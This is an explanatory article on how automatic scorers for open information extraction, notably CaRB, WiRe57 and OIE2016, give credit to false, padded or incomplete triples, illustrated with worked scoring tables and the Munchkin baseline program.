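# How automatic scoring gives credit to false, irrelevant and incomplete outputs

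## What do automatic scorers compare, and what do they stand in for?

Information extraction is the task of turning text into structured records of the facts it states. Take the sentence "Sen. Mitchell, who is from Maine, is a lawyer." A reader would draw two facts from it, which Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *BenchIE*, write as follows:

- (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Maine)
- (Sen. Mitchell; is; a lawyer)

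A record of this shape is called a triple, and its places for the subject, the relation and the object are called slots. Once people have written down the triples that a system should find in a sentence, a program can use them as an answer key to check any system's output.

In the traditional form of the task, the relations come from a fixed list. KnowledgeNet, a dataset for filling knowledge bases, has 15 of them (Lamarche and Langlais, 2024, *BenchIEFL*). Open information extraction (OIE) has no such list. *CaRB* (Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam, 2019) describes it as forming tuples from sentences "without a fixed relation vocabulary", so in practice the system mostly takes the relation from the words of the sentence. Other programs then use the triples for tasks such as answering questions. This freedom makes scoring harder, because a system could put "from" in the object slot, or write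 "lawyer" without its article, and many readers would not object.

A scorer is the program, rule or model that makes the comparison. It returns a proxy score, a number that is easy to compute and stands in for a quality that is hard to measure. For OIE, that quality is whether the system found the facts in the sentence and added none of its own. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, described an automatic translation metric as a predictor of human judgment whose prediction error shows how good it is. A predictor may do well on average and still be wrong about a particular output.

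### Precision, recall and F1

Most of the older scorers count tokens, which are words or word-like units. Precision is the share of the output that is in the key, recall is the share of the key that is in the output, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

- precision = shared units / units in the output
- recall = shared units / units in the key
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

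The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a system gains little by raising one at the expense of the other.

For triples the counting goes slot by slot. Léchelle, Gotti and Langlais (2018), in *WiRe57*, give the formulas for an output triple t and a key triple g, where k runs over the slots and |t| is the number of words in t:

- precision(t, g) = Σₖ |tₖ ∩ gₖ| / |t|
- recall(t, g) = Σₖ |tₖ ∩ gₖ| / |g|

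The scorer can pair two triples only if they share at least one word in each of the three slots. It takes the pair with the highest F1 first, then the next best, until no more triples can be paired, and then totals the words over all pairs. Word order within a slot doesn't matter.

Suppose a system returns these two triples for the sentence about Mitchell:

- (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Maine)
- (Sen. Mitchell; is from; a lawyer)

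The first is right. The second is false, since nobody in the sentence comes from a lawyer, but it shares five of its six tokens with the key's (Sen. Mitchell; is; a lawyer). Only "from" is out of place. The scores depend heavily on the unit:

| Unit | In the output | In the key | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Whole facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

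The output is nearly perfect when scored by tokens, but half of the facts it states are wrong, and half of those it should have stated are missing.

### The main kinds of scorer

Exact match gives credit only if the output equals an entry in the key. Scorers usually tidy both strings first. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) lists the standard steps: lowercasing, removing articles and punctuation, and collapsing spaces. Over a set of questions,

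- exact match = outputs equal to some key entry / all outputs

Even people lose points under exact match. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a dataset of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions, scored one person's answers against those of others. The person reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on token F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair scores 0 on exact match. With "the" removed, the answers have two and four tokens and share two, so their F1 is 0.67.

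Containment match gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output, which suits language models that reply in full sentences. The crudest version looks only for the characters, so "art" counts as present in "party". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) considers that version too permissive and requires a complete word or phrase. Even then, long outputs have an advantage. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in vision-language models, warns of inflated scores when a model's written-out reasoning happens to mention the reference string. Containment can also miss a right answer. In a case from *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a correct reply in Russian got no credit because it used inflected forms of "Brazil" and "Portugal", while the reference answer had the dictionary forms.

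Token overlap gives partial credit for shared words. Token F1 is one form of it, and *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system that answers questions with passages from research papers, still uses word-level precision and recall as its primary measure. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, also count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, guards against outputs that score well by repeating a word from the reference. The output "the the the the the the the" has a precision of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat", since every word of it occurs there. BLEU therefore credits a word no more often than it occurs in any single reference, which lowers the precision to 2/7. It then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words and multiplies it by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 if the total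 length of the output, c, exceeds that of the closest references, r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without it, the two-word output "of the" could score perfectly against a long sentence.

Fuzzy string match typically counts the character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference answer, and accepts the output if there are few enough. This allows for small typing errors, but it can also accept "1988" when the reference answer is "1989", because the two differ by only one character.

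Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the score is the closeness of the two vectors. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scoring methods, reports that these scores handle variation in wording better than lexical scores do, but that a sentence and its negation may come out as similar.

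A language-model judge receives the question, the reference answer, the output and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, which is sometimes wrong. The instructions for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, include graded examples. An answer that gives the right acronym and then spells it out counts as correct. "Polk County" counts as incorrect when the reference answer is "Faulkner County", though token F1 would give "Polk County" on its own half marks for the word "County". "1.5" counts as incorrect for the software version "1.5.0" because it is incomplete.

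### Why word overlap became the default

For years, OIE researchers used human judgment rather than automatic scores meant to stand in for it. They pooled the output of several systems, and annotators marked a sample of the triples as correct or incorrect. Léchelle and colleagues show that these judgments could be subjective. In one evaluation, an annotator approved (its; has; parent) but rejected the similar triple (his; has; coming trip). Researchers also couldn't compute recall, because they had no list of the facts that the systems should have found.

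The other obstacle was the time and money that human evaluation took. According to Papineni and colleagues, human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to test changes daily. The work also couldn't be reused for another set of outputs. A set of reference translations has to be paid for only once, and Papineni and colleagues point out that scoring a new system then takes seconds.

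A reusable key lists only a few of the many valid wordings of a fact. In a sentence from CaRB, Senator Mitchell is confident that he has enough votes to block a measure by procedural means. The key has one triple for this sentence, with an object that runs to the end of the sentence. A system that stops after "sufficient votes" has still found the core of the fact, but it would get no credit under exact match. Gashteovski and colleagues list 46 acceptable triples for the same sentence. Benchmark builders rarely made such long lists. They adopted word overlap instead, so that a right answer in other words would get at least some credit.

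BLEU's designers acknowledged that it can penalize a good translation for its wording. If every reference has "economy of East Asia", the fluent "East Asian economy" loses points. They expected such accidents to cancel out when systems are compared over a whole test set, with references by several translators. For comparisons of this kind, Papineni reports correlations with human judges of 0.94 to 0.99 for translations into English from four languages. But the argument holds only if accidents of wording affect all systems alike. It doesn't show that the score is reliable for a single output, or for a system whose errors tend to preserve the words of the references.

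### Two kinds of scorer error

A scorer false positive is a wrong output that the scorer accepts, and a scorer false negative is a right output that it rejects. Both appear in a small constructed test where the question is "Who painted *Nighthawks*?" and the key is "Edward Hopper". *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives the fourth output below as an example of the known weakness of containment.

| Output | Right? | Exact match | Containment | One shared token |
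|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Hopper | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Edward Hopper painted it | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Hopper | yes | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper | no | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Edward Weston | no | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Exact match produces two false negatives and no false positives. Containment produces one of each, and the loosest rule produces no false negatives and two false positives. Each rule requires a certain degree of resemblance to the key. Wrong answers often resemble the key about as much as right ones do, since they use the same names and vocabulary, so a looser rule can accept more of both.

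*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers. These rules can fail to match equivalent answers in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The researchers then gave language models the answers that one of the checkers had not accepted. A model with seven billion parameters accepted 59% of the correct answers among them, but about one in five of the answers it accepted was wrong (a precision of 0.79). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such tools, also finds that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In a comparison in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one of three rule-based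 checkers rejected "f(x) = 2x" even though the answer key was identical.

The trade is common but not inevitable. Lamarche and Langlais loosened exact matching for OIE in a few specific ways. For example, their scorer ignores capitals and punctuation, and can split (He; is; Canadian and a musician) into two triples before it looks for a match. The F1 of the scorer's decisions, measured against matches they had made by hand, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. Each change allowed for a difference they knew to be harmless, which is much safer than loosening the criteria for every output. Huang and colleagues got a smaller gain by running a model only on the answers that the rules had rejected. Recall rose by about three points over the whole set of answers, and precision stayed above 98%.

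### False, irrelevant and missing facts

A false fact is one that the source does not support, and the error can be subtle. For example, Lamarche and Langlais cite a sentence about what happens when two hydrophobic (water-repelling) particles come very close to each other. The triple (two hydrophobic particles; come; very close) leaves out the "when", so it presents a condition as an event.

OIE benchmarks check whether an output is faithful to its source text, which may itself be wrong. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes faithfulness from truth with the example of an article that gives the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats the mistake is faithful but false, and correcting the mistake would make it true but unfaithful. When a model answers a question without a source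 text, only the truth of its answer can be checked.

A fact is irrelevant if it carries no useful information without its context. In another of Lamarche and Langlais's sentences, a man and his friends reportedly made bombs for fun on the outskirts of Murray, Utah. The triple (his friends; were said to have made bombs on; the outskirts) may be true, but it would be of little use in a knowledge base because it leaves out the name of the town.

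A fact is missing if the source states it but the output or the key omits it. If a system returned only (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Maine) for the opening sentence, the output would be missing the senator's profession. If the annotators had overlooked the profession, the key would be missing it, and a system that correctly extracted it would lose precision. The key can also contain the other two faults. Lamarche and Langlais found the particles and the bombs examples in an answer key, and any system that repeats a false triple from the key earns credit for it.

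## How can a false fact score as well as a true one?

A false triple can earn credit even when the answer key is right, because token overlap measures how many words two triples share, not whether they make the same claim. CaRB, a benchmark published in 2019, is a clear example. It consists of sentences, an answer key written by crowd workers, and a scorer. Researchers still report results on it. *DiffIE* (Fedorov and Malykh, 2026) lists CaRB scores for nine extraction systems, with F1 between 45 and 56 out of 100.

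### How CaRB turns triples into a score

Bhardwaj and colleagues took the scorer of WiRe57 as their model and changed several of its rules. For each sentence, CaRB's scorer works as follows:

1. It makes a table with a row for every key triple and a column for every output triple. If an extraction has more than three parts, the extra ones join the object slot.
2. In each cell it compares the two triples slot by slot and computes token precision and recall for the pair. The pair gets no credit unless the two relation slots share at least one word. (WiRe57 requires a shared word in all three slots.)
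3. For recall, it takes the highest recall in each row and averages these figures. One output triple may be the best match for several key triples.
4. For precision, it pairs output triples with key triples one to one, starting with the best match, and averages the precision of the output triples. An output triple without a partner counts as zero.

With K key triples gᵢ and N output triples tⱼ,

- recall = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ recall(tⱼ, gᵢ)
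- precision = (1/N) Σⱼ precision(tⱼ, partner of tⱼ)

Bhardwaj and colleagues used different pairing rules for recall and precision. Recall can use the same output triple more than once, so that a system isn't penalized heavily for packing several key facts into one triple. Precision pairs triples one to one, to penalize systems that return several near-copies of the same triple.

The sentence about the senator from Maine has two key triples. If a system again returns one true and one false triple, the table looks like this, with precision first in each cell and recall second:

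| Key triple | Output (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Maine) | Output (Sen. Mitchell; is from; a lawyer) |
|---|---|---|
| (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Maine) | 5/5, 5/5 | 4/6, 4/5 |
| (Sen. Mitchell; is; a lawyer) | 3/5, 3/5 | 5/6, 5/5 |

The highest recall in each row is 5/5, so recall is 1.00. The best one-to-one pairs lie on the diagonal, and their precision averages (5/5 + 5/6) / 2 = 0.92. That gives an F1 of 0.96, slightly more than the 0.95 under WiRe57's rules, although half of the output is false.

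### A false triple that beats a true one

In that example the false triple scored a little lower than the true one. Gashteovski and colleagues show that it can also score higher. They use the sentence about Mitchell's votes, for which CaRB's key has a single triple. Read in order, its three slots give the whole sentence:

- subject: "Sen. Mitchell" (2 tokens)
- relation: "is confident he has" (4 tokens)
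- object: "sufficient votes to block such a measure with procedural actions" (10 tokens)

The triple has 16 tokens. There is only one key triple and one output triple, so the table has one cell and the sentence's score is the score of that pair. The pair's F1 simplifies to 2m / (n₁ + n₂), where m is the number of shared tokens and n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two triples in tokens. The outputs below all have the right subject and relation, and differ only in the object.

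| Object of the output triple | Acceptable? | Shared tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient | no | 7 | 1.00 | 7/16 = 0.44 | 0.61 |
| procedural actions | no | 8 | 1.00 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| sufficient actions | no | 8 | 1.00 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| sufficient votes | yes | 8 | 1.00 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| sufficient procedural actions | no | 9 | 1.00 | 9/16 = 0.56 | 0.72 |

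Mitchell has votes, not actions, so only the triple with "sufficient votes" as its object is true. Two false triples score the same as the true one, and a third, with three words in its object, scores higher. Precision is perfect in every row, so it can't separate true triples from false ones. Friedrich, Gashteovski and colleagues (2021) point out in *AnnIE* that the true triple has lower recall than the false one with the three-word object.

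Two features of the scorer produce this result. Every token has the same weight, so "votes", the main word of the object, counts for no more than "to" or "a". The scorer also treats each slot as what Léchelle and colleagues call a bag of words, ignoring the grammatical relations between the words. In the sentence, "sufficient" describes the votes, and the procedural actions are the means of blocking the measure. In the false triple, "sufficient" describes the actions, and Mitchell has them. But "sufficient", "procedural" and "actions" all occur in the key's object slot, so all three earn full credit.

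When each slot of an output contains only words from the matching slot of the key, precision is 1.00, and F1 for a given key triple depends only on the output's length. The key's object has ten different words. Any of the 45 possible pairs, including "sufficient votes", gives an F1 of 0.67. Any of the 120 possible sets of three words gives 0.72, so even (Sen. Mitchell; is confident he has; to a with) outscores the true triple.

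The short true triple should lose some recall under CaRB, because it leaves out part of the fact. A longer true object, "sufficient votes to block such a measure", would score 0.90, and the complete key triple would score 1.00, so a system still does best by copying the right words in full. But recall counts recovered words even when the system has combined them into a false claim, so a partial answer can score higher by adding any other word from the key.

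The outputs in the table are illustrations of what the scorer allows. They don't show how often systems make such mistakes, and some systems couldn't make all of them. Fedorov and Malykh's system labels the words of a sentence and keeps the longest unbroken run for each slot, so it couldn't skip the words between "sufficient" and "procedural". It could still return "procedural actions", which is an unbroken run and scores the same as the true answer.

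Real systems return triples that are false because a single word is missing. Léchelle and colleagues report that ClausIE, a rule-based system, extracted (New Delhi; is; India). If the answer key had (New Delhi; is in; India), CaRB's scorer would give this triple a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89.

### Losing "not" costs as much as losing "the"

Every token has the same weight, so the penalty for omitting a word is the same for every word. In the following constructed case, the key is (the agency; did not approve; the drug), which has seven tokens.

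| Output | True? | Shared tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (the agency; did not approve; drug) | yes | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| (the agency; did approve; the drug) | no | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| (the agency; failed to approve; the drug) | yes | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (the drug; did not approve; the agency) | no | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The output that drops "not" reverses the claim, but it gets the same score as the one that drops "the", which has essentially the same meaning as the key. The third output also means the same as the key, but it scores well below the reversed claim because it words the negation differently. It gets the same score as the last output, which swaps the two nouns so that the drug has failed to approve the agency, but in which both instances of "the" still match.

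The answer key of OIE2016, a benchmark that preceded CaRB, contained a similar error. One sentence used in both benchmarks contains the clause "the state containing only zeros can not occur", but OIE2016's key reduced this to (the state containing only zeros; occur). CaRB's workers restored the missing words and wrote (the state containing only zeros; can not occur). If a system returned the false version today, all six of its tokens would match CaRB's eight, and it would have an F1 of 0.86.

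*DetIE* (Vasilkovsky, Alekseev and colleagues, 2022) states that CaRB filters out stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". The published examples don't fit that description, because the recall of 0.50 for "sufficient votes" is 8/16, which requires words such as "to", "a" and "with" to count. Filtering stopwords wouldn't necessarily help the scorer catch a missing or added negation, since many stopword lists include "not". With such a list, the reversed claim about the agency would lose no points.

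Fedorov and Malykh also use this kind of overlap inside their extraction system. The system draws many candidate triples for a sentence, treats two of them as equivalent if their F1 is at least 0.9, and returns the most frequent member of each group. From a sentence containing "the drug, not approved by the agency", it might draw both (the drug; not approved by; the agency) and (the drug; approved by; the agency). The first triple has seven tokens and the second has the same tokens without "not", so their F1 is 12/13, or 0.92. The system would group them together and return whichever it had drawn more often.

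### Which errors lower the score?

CaRB's scorer does penalize many wrong outputs, some much more heavily than its predecessor did. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of "I ate an apple", for which the key is (I; ate; an apple). If a system returns (ate; an apple; I), CaRB gives it zero precision and zero recall because the relation slots share no words. OIE2016's scorer gave this output full marks because it joined the three slots into one string before comparing words.

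The penalty is smaller when the relation stays in the correct slot. (an apple; ate; I) would still match on "ate", giving it a precision and recall of 0.25. The tuple with the agency and drug swapped scored 0.71 because its slots had more words in common. Swaps lower the score most when the subject and object share no words and the relation is short.

A wrong name also lowers the score, because it adds a word that isn't in the key. But in a short triple, the other words can still earn most of the credit. CaRB requires a shared word only in the relation, so it would give the false triple (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Texas) a precision and recall of 0.80 against the key triple (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Maine). WiRe57's scorer would give the false triple nothing, because the object slots don't overlap.

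Systems also can't raise their scores by repeating a word from the key, which worked with OIE2016. In Fedorov and Malykh's reproduction of CaRB's token matching, a repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in both slots.

Sometimes CaRB penalizes a bad output for a reason that has little to do with what is wrong with it. Kolluru, Adlakha and colleagues (2020), in *OpenIE6*, discuss the sentence "Talks resumed between USA and China". A system that always splits phrases at "and" would return two triples that make no sense:

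- (Talks; resumed; between USA)
- (Talks; resumed; between China)

The key contains the undivided triple. CaRB gives this output a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.57. The first fragment has perfect precision because all its words are in the key, and the second gets zero because no key triple is left to match it with. The first fragment alone would have an F1 of 0.80. The output is penalized for having two triples where the key has one, and returning either fragment alone would avoid this penalty.

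### The case for CaRB, and how far it goes

Bhardwaj and colleagues built CaRB because they found many errors and omissions in OIE2016, an answer key produced automatically from a dataset made for another task. For CaRB, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote new triples for 1,282 of the same sentences after passing a test in a tutorial. Their guidelines were to look for every assertion in a sentence, write only what the sentence implies, include as much relevant information as possible in each argument, and give each indivisible fact its own triple.

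To compare the two keys, two of CaRB's authors annotated 50 sentences themselves. Working separately, they reached an agreement of 83 F1, and they then resolved their differences to make an expert key. Measured against it with token-level matching, the two benchmarks scored as follows:

| Measure | CaRB's key | OIE2016's key |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

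CaRB's lead was similar under a second rule that ignores the slots (0.73 against 0.57). Both rules count shared words, so they could give credit to a false triple in either key. The absolute figures are therefore doubtful, but this problem affects both benchmarks, and a gap this large is good evidence that CaRB's key is cleaner. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of key. OIE2016's developers had reported an F1 of 95.8 for the same dataset against their own expert annotation. They required only the main word of each slot to match, which Bhardwaj and colleagues think may explain the difference.

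The two benchmarks also ranked a pair of systems differently. OIE2016 ranked PropS above ClausIE at every point of the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision and recall change as a system discards its less confident triples. CaRB put ClausIE well ahead, with an F1 of 0.450 against 0.319. Bhardwaj and colleagues had crowd workers compare the two systems' output on 100 randomly chosen test sentences. For each sentence, four workers saw the triples from both systems in random order and chose the better set or called them equal. ClausIE won on 69 sentences and PropS on 15, with 16 ties.

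That is far too lopsided to be chance, and it shows that CaRB ranked this pair correctly. But this is only one pair, and the gap between the two systems was large. The workers came from the group that Bhardwaj and colleagues had trained to write the answer key, so they probably judged triples by the same standard used to write it. They also judged whole sets of triples, and the better of two sets can still contain false ones. The result therefore supports CaRB for telling a good system from a much weaker one, but it does not show whether a high score for a particular triple means that the triple is true.

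A later human evaluation contradicted CaRB's ranking of two systems. Kolluru and colleagues, including two of CaRB's three authors, compared CIGL-OIE with OpenIE6, which adds a component that splits phrases joined by words such as "and". CIGL-OIE scored higher on CaRB, with an F1 of 54.0 against 52.7. Two of the researchers judged the triples from 100 sentences with such phrases, without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed on 93% of the triples. OpenIE6 had returned 222 correct triples and CIGL-OIE only 131, at nearly the same precision (78.8% and 77.9%).

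The sample included only sentences with joined phrases, but those are the sentences on which the two systems should differ, so the restriction does little to justify CaRB's ranking. Kolluru and colleagues attribute the reversal to the rule for recall. A system scores much lower if it splits a phrase that belongs together, as in the example of the talks, but its recall doesn't fall if it leaves several separate facts joined in one long triple.

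## How do irrelevant words and missing facts escape the score?

CaRB gives credit to false triples assembled from the words of the key. Its predecessor, OIE2016, also let systems pad their triples with irrelevant words without lowering their scores. Stanovsky and Dagan (2016), in *Creating a Large Benchmark for Open Information Extraction*, built the OIE2016 key automatically from QA-SRL, a dataset in which people wrote questions about the verbs in a sentence, such as "Who left something?", and answered them with words from the sentence. A program joined each verb with every combination of the answers, producing 10,359 triples for 3,200 sentences, about 13 times as many triples as the largest earlier key.

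The original scorer compared only the grammatical heads of phrases, which are their main words, such as "votes" in "sufficient votes to block such a measure". An output triple counted as correct if its heads matched those of a key triple in every slot. Stanovsky and Dagan chose this rule so that systems wouldn't lose credit for leaving out a preposition or an auxiliary verb. *Systematic Comparison of Neural Architectures and Training Approaches for Open Information Extraction* (Hohenecker, Mtumbuka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of (Trump; is; president of the U.S.), which the rule accepts when the key has "Donald Trump" as the subject.

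The head rule catches some errors that CaRB's scorer misses. It would reject the claim that Senator Mitchell has "sufficient procedural actions", because "votes" is missing. But it ignores every word except the head. If the key has (John; could not join; the band), a system can drop "not" and keep full credit, since the head of the relation is still "join". A system can also add words without losing credit. In *Supervised Open Information Extraction*, Stanovsky, Michael and colleagues (2018) want the rule to accept both "the sheriff" and "the sheriff standing against the wall", and they concede that it "may sometimes be too lenient".

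The scorer that Stanovsky and Dagan later put online used word overlap instead. According to Léchelle and colleagues, more than half of the words in an output triple had to match the key triple. Stanovsky and Dagan write in the notes to their code that they made the scoring slightly more lenient after publication, and that this changed the systems' absolute scores but not their relative performance. But they tested only genuine extractors, so their check couldn't show how a program written to exploit the leniency would score.

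### Munchkin

Léchelle and colleagues wrote such a program, called Munchkin. It has 25 lines and does no analysis of the sentence. It returns the whole sentence again and again, cut at different points, with a lower confidence each time. From "I ate an apple and an orange" it would return:

- (I; ate; an apple and an orange)
- (I; ate an; apple and an orange)
- (I; ate an apple; and an orange)

and so on. On OIE2016, Munchkin scored well above the genuine extraction systems.

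Two missing penalties made this possible. The scorer took nothing off for length, so the whole sentence was as good as a short triple. It also took nothing off for words in the wrong slot, so Munchkin could cut the sentence anywhere. (Taken literally, the requirement that more than half of the output's words match would limit padding. The published code evidently set no effective limit, since Léchelle and colleagues found that it did not penalize long triples.)

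Repeating the sentence also helped Munchkin's score, because the scorer let each output match only one key triple, and a single copy could therefore earn credit for only one fact. Suppose the key for the fruit sentence is (I; ate; an apple) and (I; ate; an orange). Four of the seven words in each of Munchkin's triples match either key triple. That is more than half, so the first two outputs would match one key triple each and earn perfect precision and recall. The later copies have nothing left to match, but they have lower confidence, so one point on the precision-recall curve excludes them.

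Bhardwaj and colleagues found that repeating a word could also exploit the scorer. It compared every word of the output with every word of the key, so a repeated word could match the same key word each time. With the key (I; ate; an apple), all three words of the output (apple; apple; apple) would count as matches. BLEU's designers had guarded against this trick in machine translation more than a decade earlier. The scorer also went through the key triples in arbitrary order and gave each one the first output that passed, even if a better one came later, so a system's score could depend on the order of the key.

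Léchelle and colleagues point out that the RelVis toolkit, like the OIE2016 benchmark, doesn't penalize overlong triples. RelVis accepted an output if it contained the key triple, and its relaxed mode ignored the boundaries between slots. In that mode, an output containing the whole sentence matches any key triple that takes all its words from that sentence.

### Charging for extra words

Léchelle and colleagues released the WiRe57 benchmark with these findings. It measures precision by token, so every irrelevant word lowers precision. It also pairs triples only if they share a word in each slot, which limits the credit for misplaced words.

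One of its sentences has 15 words. It begins "His parents are Ashkenazi Jews", and the other ten words are about the couple's flight from Hungary in World War II. One of the key triples is (His parents; are; Ashkenazi Jews). Against that triple, four possible outputs would score as follows:

| Output | Words | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (His parents; are; Ashkenazi Jews) | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
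| (His parents; are; Ashkenazi Jews who … World War II) | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (His; parents are; Ashkenazi Jews who … World War II) | 15 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| (His; parents; are Ashkenazi Jews who … World War II) | 15 | no match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are Munchkin's. One gets a low score, and the other gets nothing because the relation slots have no word in common.

The new scorer also exposed padding in the output of real systems. Léchelle and colleagues ran seven of them on the benchmark's 57 sentences. In the triples that matched one in the key, 83% of ReVerb's words also appeared in the key triple, but only 59% of PropS's did. MinIE had the highest F1, 0.358. It returned 252 triples, of which 134 matched, 10 of them exactly. Léchelle and colleagues take the high precision and recall within the matched pairs as a sign that their pairing rule works. The figures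 show that the paired triples share many words, but they are weaker evidence that the outputs are true, as the false triples about Senator Mitchell illustrate.

WiRe57 also adds up the words in all of a system's triples, so a long triple affects the total more than a short one. Suppose a system returns one correct triple of 15 words and three false ones of three words each, which match nothing. Its precision is 15/24, or 0.63, although three of its four triples are false. CaRB averages the precision of the triples instead, and would give this system 0.25.

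### How a missing fact earns credit

Bhardwaj and colleagues had a different complaint about WiRe57 and OIE2016, which both let an output triple match only one key triple. A system that packs two facts into one triple therefore gets credit for only one of them. For the fruit sentence, they compare a system that returns (I; ate; an apple and an orange) with one that returns (I; ate; an apple) and omits the orange. OIE2016's scorer gives both systems a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted the merged triple to have higher recall, so CaRB can use an output more than once when calculating recall.

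This change also helps the system that left out the orange. Its single triple is the best available match for both key triples:

- For (I; ate; an apple), it recovers all four words, so recall is 4/4.
- For (I; ate; an orange), it recovers "I", "ate" and "an", so recall is 3/4.

The average is 0.875, which Bhardwaj and colleagues give as 0.87. The system found one of the two facts, so recall counted by facts is 0.5. The extra credit comes from three words that have nothing to do with an orange.

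| Output | CaRB precision | CaRB recall | CaRB F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (I; ate; an apple) | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| (I; ate; an apple and an orange) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| both facts in separate triples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The merged triple gets full recall, as intended. Its precision is only 4/7, because precision is still calculated against a single key triple, so the words about the other fruit count as extra. The system that never mentions the orange therefore scores 20 F1 points higher than the one that mentions both fruits.

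The effect grows with the number of missing facts. If the sentence lists n things that I ate, each with "an", a system that returns only one of them has

- CaRB recall = (1 + 0.75 × (n − 1)) / n = 0.75 + 0.25/n
- recall by facts = 1/n

With ten foods, CaRB's recall is 0.775 and the recall by facts is 0.10. CaRB's recall never falls below 0.75, however many foods the system leaves out.

Lists like this are an extreme case. A missing fact earns nothing if its relation shares no word with the relation of any output triple, so a triple about the apple would earn no credit for "and drank a coffee". But many relations contain "is" or "was", and facts from one sentence often have the same subject. If a system found only that Senator Mitchell is from Maine, it would still match three of the five words in the missing triple (Sen. Mitchell; is; a lawyer). The inflation also varies between sentences,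 so no fixed correction would remove it.

WiRe57 is stricter here. It uses the apple triple once and gives it a recall of 4/8, which happens to equal the recall by facts. In *When to Use What*, a comparison of OIE systems, training data and benchmarks, Pei, Jindal and colleagues (2023) also note that WiRe57 penalizes recall more than CaRB does when a system returns fewer triples than the key contains.

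Whether a merged triple deserves full recall is debatable. Stanovsky and Dagan found that OIE systems share a principle that each triple should be as short as possible without losing information. From "Bell distributes electronic and building products", for example, ClausIE produces one triple for each kind of product. Lamarche and Langlais compromise in their benchmark by accepting a triple that combines two facts from the key but rejecting one that combines three or more as too noisy for later use.

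### Several wordings of one fact

A system may also return the same fact more than once. Gashteovski and colleagues give the example of a system that returns (Sen. Mitchell; has sufficient votes to block; such a measure) and then the same triple again with only "measure" as its object. They argue that earlier benchmarks reward systems for such duplicates.

That isn't true of CaRB for this sentence. Its key has only one triple for the sentence, so the second output is left unpaired, and precision falls from 0.60 to 0.30 while recall stays the same. A duplicate can earn credit only if the key has a spare triple that resembles it, as it does for the fruit sentence. If a system returns (I; ate; an apple) and (I; ate up; an apple) but omits the orange, the second triple can pair with the key triple about the orange, because both contain "I", "ate" and "an".

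| Scorer | Precision, recall and F1 for the apple triple alone | With the reworded duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| OIE2016 (word overlap) | 1.00, 0.50, 0.67 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| WiRe57 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.78, 0.88, 0.82 |
| CaRB | 1.00, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.88, 0.84 |

OIE2016's scorer gives a perfect score to output that says the same thing twice. WiRe57's scorer deducts some precision for the different wording, but F1 still rises by 15 points. CaRB's F1 falls, as its one-to-one rule for precision was meant to ensure. But CaRB still gives the duplicate a precision of 0.60 instead of zero, so it can raise the average of a system whose other triples score below 0.60.

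Some keys require duplicates for full recall. Stanovsky and Dagan's program writes four triples for a sentence in which Barack Obama, the U.S. president, is determined to win the majority vote in Washington and Arizona, because it combines each of two names for the subject with each of two places. The sentence reports only two aims of one person, so a system that states each aim once, under the name "Barack Obama", leaves two of the four key triples unmatched. Stanovsky and Dagan later dealt with a similar problem in the key for "John went home, he was hungry", which originally had both (John; was; hungry) and (he; was; hungry). They removed the second triple because some systems may leave it out by design.

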